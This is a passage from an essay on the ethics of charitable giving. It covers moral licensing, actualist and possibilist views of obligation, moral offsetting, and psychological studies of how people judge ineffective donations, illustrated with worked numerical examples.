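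Whether the challenge did good overall then depends on which charities lost money. If the people who tipped buckets would otherwise have given to charities about as effective as the ALS Association, the challenge did good even if much of the money was diverted. But if MacAskill's ratio of 500 to one is roughly right for the association's work, diverting just $1 in every $500 from malaria nets would have cancelled out the benefit. That is $200,000 out of $100 million, too little to show up in any of the figures above.

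## What moral licensing would change about right and wrong

The evidence that doing good makes people do less good later is weak, except perhaps when other people are watching, as *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) found. But suppose that serving at the food bank on Saturday does make the lawyer give less money later. Someone might conclude that her volunteering was wrong, that she should have planned for her lapse, or that there was no lapse because she had already done her share. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own argument.

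### How much later giving would have to fall

Her five hours are worth $100 to the food bank. Suppose volunteering reduces her later gifts to the malaria charity by L, and a dollar again does k times as much good there as at the food bank. Then volunteering does net harm compared with staying at home if and only if k × L > $100, that is, L > $100 ÷ k.

| k | Fall in later giving that cancels out the afternoon | As a share of gifts of $500 a year |
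|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 20% |
| 3 | $33 | 7% |
| 10 | $10 | 2% |
| 20 | $5 | 1% |
| 100 | $1 | 0.2% |

If C is 100 times as good as B, k is 20, so a fall of just over $5 in the gift would outweigh the good done by her afternoon. In the earlier illustration, a licensing effect of 0.18 reduced the average gift by about $7, which would outweigh that good only if k is above 14. An effect of 0.51 reduced the gift by about $20, so k would only need to be above about 5. With no licensing effect, no fall in giving would offset the good done by her afternoon.

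Giving money may lead to licensing too. But if she works on Saturday and gives the malaria charity $500, her later gifts to it would have to fall by $500 to cancel that out. A $20 fall would undo only 4% of the good C does, while at a k of 10 it would make B worse than doing nothing. So licensing, if it exists, is mainly a concern for good deeds that achieve little.

### The volunteering or the refusal?

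Strict utilitarians already think B is wrong when C is available, so suppose the office is closed this Saturday, which rules out C. On Sunday a friend will ask the lawyer for $100 for the malaria charity, and k is 10. If she volunteers and then gives, she does as much good as donating $1,100 to the food bank, compared with $1,000 if she stays home and gives, and $100 if she volunteers and refuses. She would in fact refuse after volunteering but give after staying home.

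It seems natural to blame the lawyer for refusing to give, not for serving soup. A driver who has drunk too much can't drive safely, so we blame him for drinking, but serving soup doesn't stop the lawyer from giving $100 the next day. And if she has never heard of moral licensing, she can hardly be at fault for failing to expect it.

Perhaps she did nothing wrong. Most people think giving to a friend's appeal is optional, so they would say she acted permissibly on both days, even though the weekend did $900 less good than if she had stayed in bed.

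Now suppose she knows all this on Friday night, and she does have a duty to do as much good as she can. It is less clear whether she should go.

### Choosing in the light of your own failings

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which the philosopher Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells. A graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper for a job interview. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the comments, the student will get no job. The professor is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't do it.

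*Actualists* think she ought to decline, because they hold that what we ought to do depends on what would actually happen if we took each option open to us now. *Possibilists* think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she could perform over the rest of her life. Both sides accept that she is able to write the comments, but they disagree about whether this matters when she won't.

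The lawyer is in the same position. An actualist would tell her to stay home on Saturday, and a possibilist would tell her to volunteer and then give.

A donor is choosing between two yearly gifts. A large gift to a highly effective charity would do 100 units of good a year, and a modest gift to an animal shelter she loves would do 20. The large gift would do 1,000 units if she kept it up for ten years, but she would come to resent it and stop giving altogether after one year, having done 100. She would happily support the shelter for all ten years, doing 200. Actualists favour the shelter and possibilists favour the large gift.

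Real donors can only guess what they would do, though philosophers usually write as if there were a definite fact about it. Let p be the chance that a donor keeps up the large gift for ten years, and suppose she otherwise stops after one. The expected value of trying the large gift is 1,000p + 100(1 − p), which is more than 200 if p is above one in nine. So on these figures, a donor who suspects she will give up, but isn't nearly certain, should still try the large gift.

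Timmerman uses the case of Selfish Sally, who has $500, to illustrate the problems with both views. If she still has the money tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives but would buy a concert ticket instead. Knowing this, she buys the ticket today. For an actualist, Sally never has a duty to save the three, simply because she is too selfish to do it. Suppose the three will die in extreme pain if she buys the ticket tomorrow, but only moderate pain if she buys it today. Under actualism, she should then buy it today, and she can say that she did her duty.

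Possibilism has trouble with a different version, in which buying the ticket today would save two lives because the profits go to a good cause. Possibilists must say that Sally ought to wait, since she could save three lives tomorrow, even though she will save nobody if she waits. Timmerman suggests imagining that she would save a billion lives by buying today and could save a billion and one tomorrow.

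Possibilists can reply that Sally has a second, conditional obligation. She ought to save three, but *given that she won't*, she ought to save two. Pummer's advice to the reluctant rescuer has a similar structure. Possibilists can also explain why a friend should tell Professor Procrastinate to decline. The friend, too, must do the most good possible, and sometimes that requires giving bad advice. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gives the example of a stubborn child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

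Some philosophers take a middle position called securitism, on which a person's options are the courses of action she can secure now by forming the right intentions. The lawyer may be able to secure both her volunteering and her donation by scheduling a $100 payment to the malaria charity on Saturday morning, before she leaves for the food bank. If she would then let the payment go through, she can do $1,100 worth of good without relying on her generosity on Sunday. Actualism, as Timmerman defines it, also compares only what is under a person's control now, so an actualist can also advise her to schedule the payment. A prediction that she will lapse is therefore a reason to stay at home only if she has no better way to guard against it.

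### Timmerman's dilemma

Timmerman thinks effective altruists have relied on both views without noticing. When critics call the movement too demanding, its leaders answer as actualists. Singer advises people to reconsider if they find they are doing something that makes them bitter. MacAskill warns that people unhappy in their jobs become less productive and may burn out, and he worries that donors who take high-paying jobs might absorb their colleagues' values. When asked to choose between the two views, Singer told Timmerman that he favoured actualism.

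But effective altruists argue like possibilists when they criticise other people's choices. They object when someone buys a fur coat and offsets the harm by donating to an animal charity, because that person could both donate and give up fur. They also object when a donor gives to a cause she loves, because the money could do more good elsewhere, even though she might keep giving to that cause for longer.

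According to Timmerman, they can't consistently do both, and neither view suits them alone:

- **If they are actualists**, they must accept strange ways of doing the most good. Partying Pete can gamble away his millions in Las Vegas this weekend or keep them. If he keeps them, he will spend them on blood diamonds, although he could give them to an effective charity. Actualism implies that he is obliged to go to Las Vegas.
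- **If they are possibilists**, they must ignore the risk that people will freely give up. Someone might have to invest all her money so as to donate more on her deathbed, even if she would then decide to donate nothing.

Timmerman's solution is a hybrid view. *Moral Obligations* (Timmerman and Cohen 2016) develops two such views, each with two kinds of "ought". Timmerman favours Single Obligation Hybridism, on which possibilists are right about a person's moral *obligation*, but actualists are usually right about what she *practically* ought to do. Sally is obliged to wait and save three people. Since she wouldn't do that, she practically ought to buy the ticket today and save two. She still acts wrongly and may deserve blame, but she avoids doing something worse.

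The table assumes that neither the lawyer nor the donor can bind herself in advance.

| View | Lawyer who would refuse the appeal after volunteering | Donor who would give up after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Ought to stay at home | Ought to support the shelter |
| Possibilism | Ought to volunteer and then give | Ought to make the large gift and keep it up |
| Timmerman's hybrid | Obliged to volunteer and give, but practically ought to stay at home | Obliged to keep up the large gift, but practically ought to support the shelter |

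Timmerman concludes that people with weak willpower often practically ought to give to less effective charities. This concession to ordinary donors is real but narrow, because a donor who would keep up a modest monthly payment to the effective charity just as reliably should choose that instead. She should give to the shelter only if her love for it is what keeps her giving.

The dilemma is also less severe than it looks. An actualist can criticise gifts to favourite causes whenever the donor would stick with a better charity once she knew about it, as many donors might. Possibilists can take burnout seriously if it leaves people *unable* to continue or makes them miserable, since misery is itself a loss of well-being. They have to ignore only the lapses that a person could avoid. Timmerman also allows that Singer's remarks may come from a distinction many utilitarians already draw between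 what makes acts right and which rules people should live by.

The hybrid view has its own problem, because it still advises Pete to go to Las Vegas. It can add that he does wrong by going, but this may not satisfy anyone who found the advice absurd. A possibilist who accepts conditional obligations can say much the same thing without a second kind of "ought". Philosophers have not reached a consensus on any of these views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

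### Can past good deeds earn a permission?

So far, refusing the appeal has counted as a lapse. The lawyer may instead think that she has earned the right to refuse.

On the strict view she has not. Only the results of her present options matter, so her past sacrifices don't count in themselves. They matter indirectly if they have left her poorer or more tired, since another gift would then be harder on her. Singer accepted this consequence in his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*. If you have just given $200 and saved a child's life, he tells you not to "celebrate your good deed by opening a bottle of champagne", because the money could go towards saving another child.

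In *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, Timmerman argues that Singer's pond can't support this conclusion. When we imagine the passer-by, we assume that such emergencies almost never happen to him. Timmerman replaces him with Unlucky Lisa. Hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes until she reaches the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child who would take five minutes to rescue. Once she enters the bank, the remaining children will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

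Singer's principle would require Lisa to keep rescuing children until she had little left beyond basic necessities, and to start again whenever she earned more. Timmerman thinks she must save a great many children, but that she may stop early at least once in the next 80 years to go to the theatre. If that is right, Singer's principle is false. Singer could reply that such intuitions are unreliable. Timmerman answers that we would then have no reason to trust our intuition about the single child in the pond either.

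Lisa's case suggests that the total burden on a person matters, including what she will have to give up later. It doesn't show that she earns moral credit for past deeds apart from that total. Pummer's exemption for people who have already sacrificed a great deal also depends on the total, since it allows that the burden over a whole life, rather than the burden now, may justify refusing. A person who has given away half her income for thirty years might therefore be justified in turning down a $100 appeal that she could easily afford.

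On this account, one Saturday at the food bank gives the lawyer very little license. Suppose she takes home $200,000 a year and her duty is to give up a tenth of it, or $20,000. Even if we count the $500 she could have earned on another Saturday, her afternoon covers only 2.5% of one year's duty. In some studies, however, psychological licensing seems to follow deeds that required no sacrifice, which on this account should give the least license.

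Anyone who bases permission on past sacrifice must also decide whether *inefficient* sacrifice counts in full. If it does, the lawyer could meet her whole duty for the year with 40 Saturdays at the food bank. The food bank would get $4,000 worth of help, whereas $20,000 given to a charity ten times as effective would do as much good as $200,000 given to the food bank. She could do a fiftieth of the good and then refuse to do more because she had already given up so much. It seems better to credit her only with the sacrifice she would have needed to do the same good effectively, which for 40 Saturdays is $400, or 2% of her duty.

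### Can good done make up for a wrong?

Someone who accepts that refusing is wrong might still hope that Saturday's good deed makes up for it. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster examines this idea using the example of Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm to animals. Jeff works out that giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities would prevent as much harm as his eating meat would cause. He would rather pay than be a vegetarian, so he donates the money and eats meat. Foerster assumes for the example that eating meat is normally wrong.

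The donation might make it permissible for Jeff to eat meat. Or eating meat might still be wrong, but the donation might keep him from becoming a morally worse person overall. Foerster sets three conditions for either kind of offsetting. The bad act must still do harm when combined with the good one, the good act must be possible without the bad one, and the person must do the good act in order to offset the bad one.

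Whether offsetting can make a wrong act permissible depends on the moral theory:

| Theory | Can it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising, possibilist | No | Jeff could donate and also give up meat |
| Maximising, actualist | Yes, if he would not otherwise donate | Giving up meat would lead him to donate less |
| Satisficing, judged over a lifetime | Yes | His acts together may do enough good |
| Satisficing, judged act by act | No | Another act's results don't count |
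| Follow the rules that would be best if people obeyed them | Probably not | A rule to donate and avoid the harm would do more good |
| Follow the rules that would be best if people accepted them | Possibly | People may obey a less demanding rule more often |
| Kantian | Not for deliberate harm | Helping some people doesn't permit using others as mere means |

The actualist answer rewards Jeff for being stingy. If he were generous enough to donate the $200 anyway, eating meat would only make things worse, so he wouldn't be permitted to eat it.

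Foerster is more confident that good deeds can offset *blame*, but thinks whether they do depends on the motive. If Jeff donates only to keep his own moral record clean, he deserves no praise, because the reason to donate is that it helps animals. If he donates partly because he doesn't want to leave the world worse off, he deserves some praise. Foerster thinks giving a kidney to a stranger is so good that even if a mixed motive left the donor with only 5% of the usual praise, that would probably outweigh the blame for eating meat.

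The lawyer's weekend is not offsetting in this sense, because her volunteering wasn't meant to make up for refusing her friend, and refusing to help someone doesn't normally harm them. Her case is closer to one that Foerster describes under Kant's wide duty to help others. If you must help Gail or Ben but need not help both, you do nothing wrong by not helping Ben once you have helped Gail. If the lawyer's duty is like this, feeding her neighbours on Saturday may leave her free to say no on Sunday. But then she has no refusal to make up for, because her duty never required her to say yes every time.

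If she does owe the malaria charity $100, an afternoon of serving food is a poor substitute. Offsetting might require the good deed to do at least as much good as avoiding the wrong would have done. If k is 10, she would then need ten Saturdays at the food bank to match the gift she refused. Another possible restriction is that only deeds beyond the call of duty can offset a wrong. On the strict view, no deed qualifies, since doing the most good is always a duty.

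Foerster also proposes *moral triaging*, which doesn't depend on whether offsetting works. Most of us have a breaking point beyond which we aren't willing to do more for morality. Foerster suggests ranking the good things we could do by how much moral reason there is to do each, divided by the effort it takes or the well-being we lose by doing it, and starting at the top. Suppose all the effort you are willing to make would be enough for either one duty or two others that are each slightly less important. On Foerster's view, you should start with the two.

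One might object that this means planning to do wrong. Foerster replies that triaging just limits the damage in case you stop early, and that you should keep going down the list if you are willing to. The method also works for good deeds that nobody has to do. Some effective altruists who would rather give more money than donate a kidney give the money first and consider the kidney later, if at all. Using this method, the lawyer would probably set up a monthly payment to the malaria charity, which takes ten minutes, before spending an afternoon at the food bank. Any feeling of having done enough would then come after the gift that does more good.

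## How people judge ineffective giving, and whether blame helps

If the lawyer told her friends that she had spent Saturday at the food bank, few would accuse her of doing wrong. Caviola and Schubert (2020), in *Is it obligatory to donate effectively?*, ran five studies, which they called preliminary, on whether people think donors must give effectively. In one, which Schubert and Caviola describe in their later book, participants imagined getting leaflets from two charities that protect children from malaria in different towns. One charity could save ten times as many children with the same money. Most participants thought it would not be wrong to ignore both leaflets. Most also thought it would not be wrong to give to the less effective charity.

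Pummer's donor with $1,000 faces almost exactly this choice, and the public's verdict is the opposite of Pummer's. Participants who saw giving as more of a duty also tended to see giving *effectively* as more of a duty. People seem to reason that if they needn't give, they can give wherever they like, which is the Common Assumption that Pummer rejects. The correlation doesn't prove that they reason this way, since some people may just be stricter about charity in general.

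### When people do object

People become stricter when nobody else can help. Another group of participants read about children drowning in a pond. A rescuer could safely save either ten children or one other child, but had no time to save all eleven. On average, participants thought that the rescuer must try to save somebody. They were also more inclined to say that the rescuer must save the ten than the first group was to say that a donor must choose the better malaria charity.

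In the pond case, unlike the leaflet case, the children are close by, the danger is immediate, and saving them costs nothing. The presence of other possible helpers predicted people's answers better than any other feature the researchers tested. When others could step in, participants felt less obliged both to help and to help effectively. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) also reports that people feel a stronger duty to be effective when they are the only ones who can help.

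This is awkward for anyone who argues from rescues to charity. In Pummer's case of the two lakes you have the only boat, and in Arm Donor only your arm can stop a train. If we judge these rescuers strictly because nobody else can help, we may not judge a donor in the same way, since a donor is never the only person who could give. Singer would answer that it doesn't matter who else could help if they aren't going to, and he seems right. If another donor is certain to fund the better malaria charity, nobody dies because you chose the other one. But if nobody else will fund it, the children you pass over die, just as a drowning child would if you walked past the pond.

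The other exception concerns waste. In several studies, participants could save either a small group or a larger group that included everyone in the small one, and most thought it wrong to save only the small group. Saving the larger group is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The same is true in the cases of Parfit's stranger with two arms and Horton's two children, so most people probably agree with the philosophers about those cases. It isn't true in Arm Donor, because the one stranger dies if you save the hundred.

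Most choices between charities are between options that would help different people, so the public's dislike of waste rarely applies to them. It might apply to the lawyer's choice to volunteer. Her $500 would buy the food bank five times as much help as her five hours of serving would provide. If the money fed everyone she would have served and others too, serving in person would be wasteful in this sense. People who would let her choose the food bank over malaria nets might still object to her serving instead of donating the money, if they saw it as wasteful.

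People also expect someone to give more effectively when allocating money is part of their job. Schubert and Caviola describe experiments that Jonathan Berman and colleagues published in 2018, in which participants learned that evaluators had rated arthritis research as more effective than cancer research. Most thought that a private donor should still support the cancer research, which appealed to them more, but that the president of a medical research centre should put arthritis first. By that standard, Helmsley could choose the cause she cared about most, but the trustees who now spend her money should choose the most effective one.

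### Ignorance or preference

Donors who give ineffectively may not know that other options would do more good, or they may know and still prefer to give that way. Ignorance excuses a donor from blame more easily than preference does.

In 2020, Schubert, Caviola and Jason Nemirow ran experiments to try to separate the two explanations. In one, 199 Americans faced six choices between a more and a less effective way of giving, such as a foreign or a local health charity. Some first read which option experts thought would save more lives. This moved them towards the more effective option in all six choices, so false beliefs were part of the problem. But participants were still more likely to identify the better option than to say they would give to it. Those who read that the foreign charity would save more lives believed it on average, but still leaned towards giving to the local one. Facts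 alone may therefore not change many minds about the lawyer's choice between her town and people abroad.

In another experiment, 297 Americans said where they would give an imaginary $1,000. They could choose any charity in the world, and they also named the charity they thought most effective. Five experts, all involved in effective altruism, then rated the answers. Of 141 people who got no guidance, not one gave to a charity that the experts considered highly effective. Another 156 had read about GiveWell and its top charities, and 40% of them did. Their answers divided as follows:

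| Charity they called most effective | Charity they gave to | Share of the informed group |
|---|---|---|
| Highly effective, according to the experts | Highly effective | 31% |
| Highly effective | Less effective | 8% |
| Less effective | Highly effective | 10% |
| Less effective | Less effective | 52% |

Only the 8% in the second row clearly recognised a highly effective charity and gave elsewhere. Most of those who gave ineffectively are in the bottom row and did not accept what they had read. They may have doubted GiveWell, or they may have dismissed the information because it reflected badly on a charity they liked, as the researchers suspected. If they dismissed it for that reason, their ignorance is a weaker excuse.

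The table uses the experts' opinions, but blame depends more on what the donors believed. Across both groups, 63% gave to a different charity from the one they had just called the most effective. Sidgwick's rule forbids knowingly doing less good than one could, so by that rule they acted wrongly. But they thought the difference was small. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the two charities were equally effective, their average answer was 3.5. Pummer's weak principle prohibits only choices that do *much* less good, so it did not apply given what these donors believed.

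It is harder to say whether donors should have found out more. In a 2015 survey that Schubert and Caviola cite, 38% of American donors had done some research before giving, and 9% had compared several charities. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, members of the public typically guessed that the best charities are only about 1.5 times as good as average ones. People who believe that have little reason to spend an evening comparing charities, even if doing so little research looks careless given how much is at stake.

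As Greaves argued, a strong enough preference can also excuse a donor. Donors who chose less effective charities felt more attached to their charities than donors who chose highly effective ones did, so some of them may have had this excuse.

### Why volunteers get the credit

Another reason for the lawyer to prefer the food bank is that people will think better of her. Johnson and Park (2021), in *Moral signaling through donations of money and time*, asked Americans to compare two people on the same salary. One spent a week building houses in Nepal, while the other gave a week's pay to a charity that hires Nepali carpenters. On a scale from -5 (the volunteer deserves more praise) to 5 (the donor does), the average was -0.84. Participants leaned slightly toward the donor when asked which gift had done more good. They praised the volunteer more because they thought she cared more and had the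 better character.

Because volunteering in Nepal might seem harder than working a normal week, Johnson and Park wrote a second pair of stories, about two vets who helped an animal charity near home. One volunteered for 40 hours and the other donated the equivalent in pay, and each gift saved ten animals. The volunteer's lead grew to 1.42 points. Participants also thought she had sacrificed more and helped the animals more, although the researchers had tried to make both equal. People who thought time reflects the self more deeply than money does favoured her the most.

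The effect extends beyond praise to romantic interest. When participants rated dating profiles based on real people's giving, hours of volunteering raised their interest nearly three times as much as donations did. This compares typical differences in hours with typical differences in dollars, so it doesn't mean that volunteering for an hour always raises interest more than donating an hour's pay.

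The Johnson and Park study closest to the lawyer's choice compares two people who sometimes work extra weekend shifts. One works a shift and donates the pay, while the other spends the same time volunteering. Participants still rated the volunteer's character slightly higher, but praise for the two did not reliably differ. In another experiment, describing a donation as "10 hours' worth of her income" also narrowed the gap, from 1.31 points to 0.86. So if the lawyer wants credit for doing C, she should tell people that she worked all Saturday for the malaria charity, which is true, not just that she gave $500.

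Johnson (2019), in *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, concluded that people praise donors more for what they give up than for what they achieve. When people see two donors side by side, however, they praise a small gift to an effective charity more than a large gift to an ineffective one, according to Johnson and Park's summary of his later work. We seldom see that comparison in ordinary life. We hear that a colleague ran a marathon for a hospice, but not what the money would have done elsewhere.

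Donors who compare charities' cost-effectiveness can make a worse impression on others. Schubert and Caviola cite a 2020 study in which people saw donors who gave from the heart as warmer and more trustworthy than donors who used estimates of cost-effectiveness. They suggest that we want friends who won't keep calculating whether helping us is worth the effort. Giving everything to one charity may also look bad. *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (2026), by Lucheschi and colleagues, reports seven studies with 1,495 participants, in which observers judged it more moral to spread help among several recipients than to concentrate it on one. Observers took spreading help as a sign of commitment to the cause. But if one charity does more good with every dollar than the rest, a donor who spreads her money does less good than if she gave it all to that charity.

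None of this means that people dislike effectiveness. Schubert and Caviola think that donors are rarely criticized for their choice of charity, and that the problem is a lack of reward for choosing well.

### What would happen if we called it wrong?

Critics could try to supply the missing incentive by telling donors that ineffective giving is wrong. But donors might resent being told this about a generous act. Some might then give nothing, and others might stop listening to anyone who talks about effectiveness. Pummer replies that a few donors switching to far better charities could make up for many lost gifts.

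The arithmetic supports him if the only alternative to criticism is silence. But critics can also give donors the facts without condemning anyone. Suppose that 1,000 people each give $100 to a charity that does 1 unit of good per dollar. Told only that another charity does more, 50 of them switch and nobody stops giving. If they also hear that their present choice is wrong, 60 switch and 100 stop. These responses are invented, and the table shows how much extra good each approach would do:

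| Units of good per dollar at the better charity | Facts only | Facts and "it is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 45,000 | 44,000 |
| 11 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 495,000 | 584,000 |

Both approaches do more good than silence in every row, as Pummer would expect. Using the word "wrong" does more good than giving only the facts if the better charity is more than 11 times as effective. At a ratio of 100, the gain from each extra donor who switches far outweighs the loss of ten donors. The same criticism at a ratio of 3 loses most of the good that the facts alone would have achieved.

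The calculation also depends on who stops giving. The people most likely to hear the criticism may be those already interested in effectiveness. If it drives away a donor who would have switched after hearing the facts alone, then at a ratio of 10 her lost $100 would have done 1,000 units of good, while persuading another donor to switch $100 adds only 900. So critics can't count every donor who leaves as the loss of one small, ineffective gift.

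Some philosophers expect strong demands to work better than this. Sachs (2019), in *Demanding the demanding*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that we should not be at all confident that demanding a lot is counterproductive. He tentatively defended what Berg calls the "fudge factor" theory, which holds that most people usually keep their commitments but fudge a little now and then, so those who accept a higher standard will do more. If this theory holds for the choice of charity, a donor who accepted that all her donations should go to the best cause might still give a tenth of them to her old favourite. If the best cause is ten times as effective as her favourite, she would still do 91% of the good she would have done by complying fully.

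Berg finds the evidence for this thin. The main evidence is an experiment in which people could cheat on a test for small bonuses, and consistently cheated by a little. Sachs takes this to mean that people don't stray far from their standards. But Berg thinks it at least as plausible that people who cheat for ten cents in a single session would cheat much more on a demanding lifelong standard, or reject it outright. Sachs himself admits that there is little evidence for the theory in this context. We also can't learn anything from the experiment about people who never accepted the standard, which includes most donors.

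Grodeck and Schoenegger (2023) ran a more direct test in *Demanding the morally demanding*. In two experiments with a total of 3,700 people, participants could give some or all of the roughly £1 they had earned to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash to very poor people. Some participants read a short argument about global poverty and how easily people in rich countries can help. Compared with people who read about parliamentary procedure, they were 11 percentage points more likely to give in the first experiment and 12 points more likely in the second, and the total given was 52% and 43% higher, respectively.

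Other participants read the same argument with an added statement that they were "morally obligated" to give. This addition made no detectable difference to how many people gave. The data ruled out a rise or fall of more than about 10% in the first experiment and 7.5% in the second. In the first experiment, donors who read the added statement seemed to give less, but this did not happen in the second.

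This counts against both the fear of a backlash and the hope that sterner language will raise more money. It is weaker evidence about the lawyer. The participants read that they should give, but she would be told that she had given badly, and people may take criticism of something they have already done much more personally. The sums were also tiny, and the researchers looked at only one decision. People did hold back from a larger long-term commitment, rating their chance of ever pledging 10% of their income at 2.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for a 1% pledge. The larger pledge is worth ten times as much, so it could still raise more money even if far fewer people took it.

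Other experiments suggest that moral appeals can increase giving without accusing anyone. Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* describes a contest to write an argument that would increase donations. Readers had a chance of winning $10 and said how much of it they would donate. All five finalists' arguments raised more than a passage from a school science book. *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017) found that even brief references to morality increased small donations online, although the researchers acknowledged that participants may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. These studies measured whether people gave, and an argument for giving could increase donations to a weak charity as easily as to a strong one.

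### Keeping the favourite

A gentler way to redirect money is to let donors keep their favourite cause and ask them to add a second one. Caviola and a co-author (2021) tested a scheme in which donors split their gift between a charity that means something to them and a highly effective one. The scheme matches the effective charity's share at a higher rate, using funds that other donors can provide. The experiments supported the idea that many people will give part of their money to an effective charity when offered suitable incentives.

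Suppose a donor moves $50 of her usual $100 to a charity ten times as effective. Even without matching, her gift now does 550 units of good, up from 100. Moving the full $100 would do 1,000. A split therefore achieves half the gain of a full switch, whatever the ratio between the two charities. A fundraiser who can persuade more than twice as many people to split as to switch should ask them to split, as long as neither request discourages anyone from giving.

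Splitting also avoids some of the social drawbacks. The donor can still tell her friends about the hospice, and Lucheschi's results suggest that they will think better of her for supporting two charities. However, *Helping One or Helping Many?* (Lucheschi, van den Bergh and Acar, 2024) found that people who divided a gift among several charities gave less later than people who gave the same total to one. Even so, if she kept dividing her money equally, her later gifts would have to fall by more than 80% before splitting did less good than giving everything to the hospice.

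Splitting the donation is a practical compromise, and strict utilitarians will say that giving half to the hospice is still wrong. They could recommend splitting anyway, for the same reason Sidgwick praised conduct that was merely better than average. On a more lenient view such as Greaves's, a donor who really loves the hospice may do nothing wrong by splitting.

### What a majority or a backlash can show

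Suppose that nine people in ten think the lawyer did nothing wrong, and that most volunteers who are told otherwise quit. The risk of volunteers quitting is a good reason to keep quiet, at least if the losses outweigh the gains, but it gives no reason to think that B was permissible. Similarly, a doctor may have to phrase a diagnosis carefully because patients storm out when they hear it, but their reaction is not evidence about what illness they have.

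On some theories, though, people's opinions and reactions do bear on whether ineffective giving is wrong. Railton's test for "wrong" refers to what people normally expect, and the leaflet study is evidence of that. On Norcross's account of the word, it may be true in most conversations that the lawyer did nothing wrong. Both could still say that she would have done much better to choose C. A backlash matters more directly to those who think we should follow whichever rules would do the most good if people accepted them. If a rule against ineffective giving would make millions of people stop giving, it is probably not one of those rules.

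We can also use public opinion to test arguments that rely on what everyone supposedly finds obvious. For example, Bruder and Tanyi's *Overdemanding Consequentialism?* (2014) investigated whether people share the intuition behind the demandingness objection. Pummer's case for a conditional duty also rests on such reactions. If most people thought it was permissible to give your arm to save the one and leave the hundred to die, he would need another way to persuade them.

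But a majority can be mistaken. People seem to excuse ineffective donors partly because somebody else could help those left out, yet nobody helps most of the children whom a malaria charity can't afford to protect.
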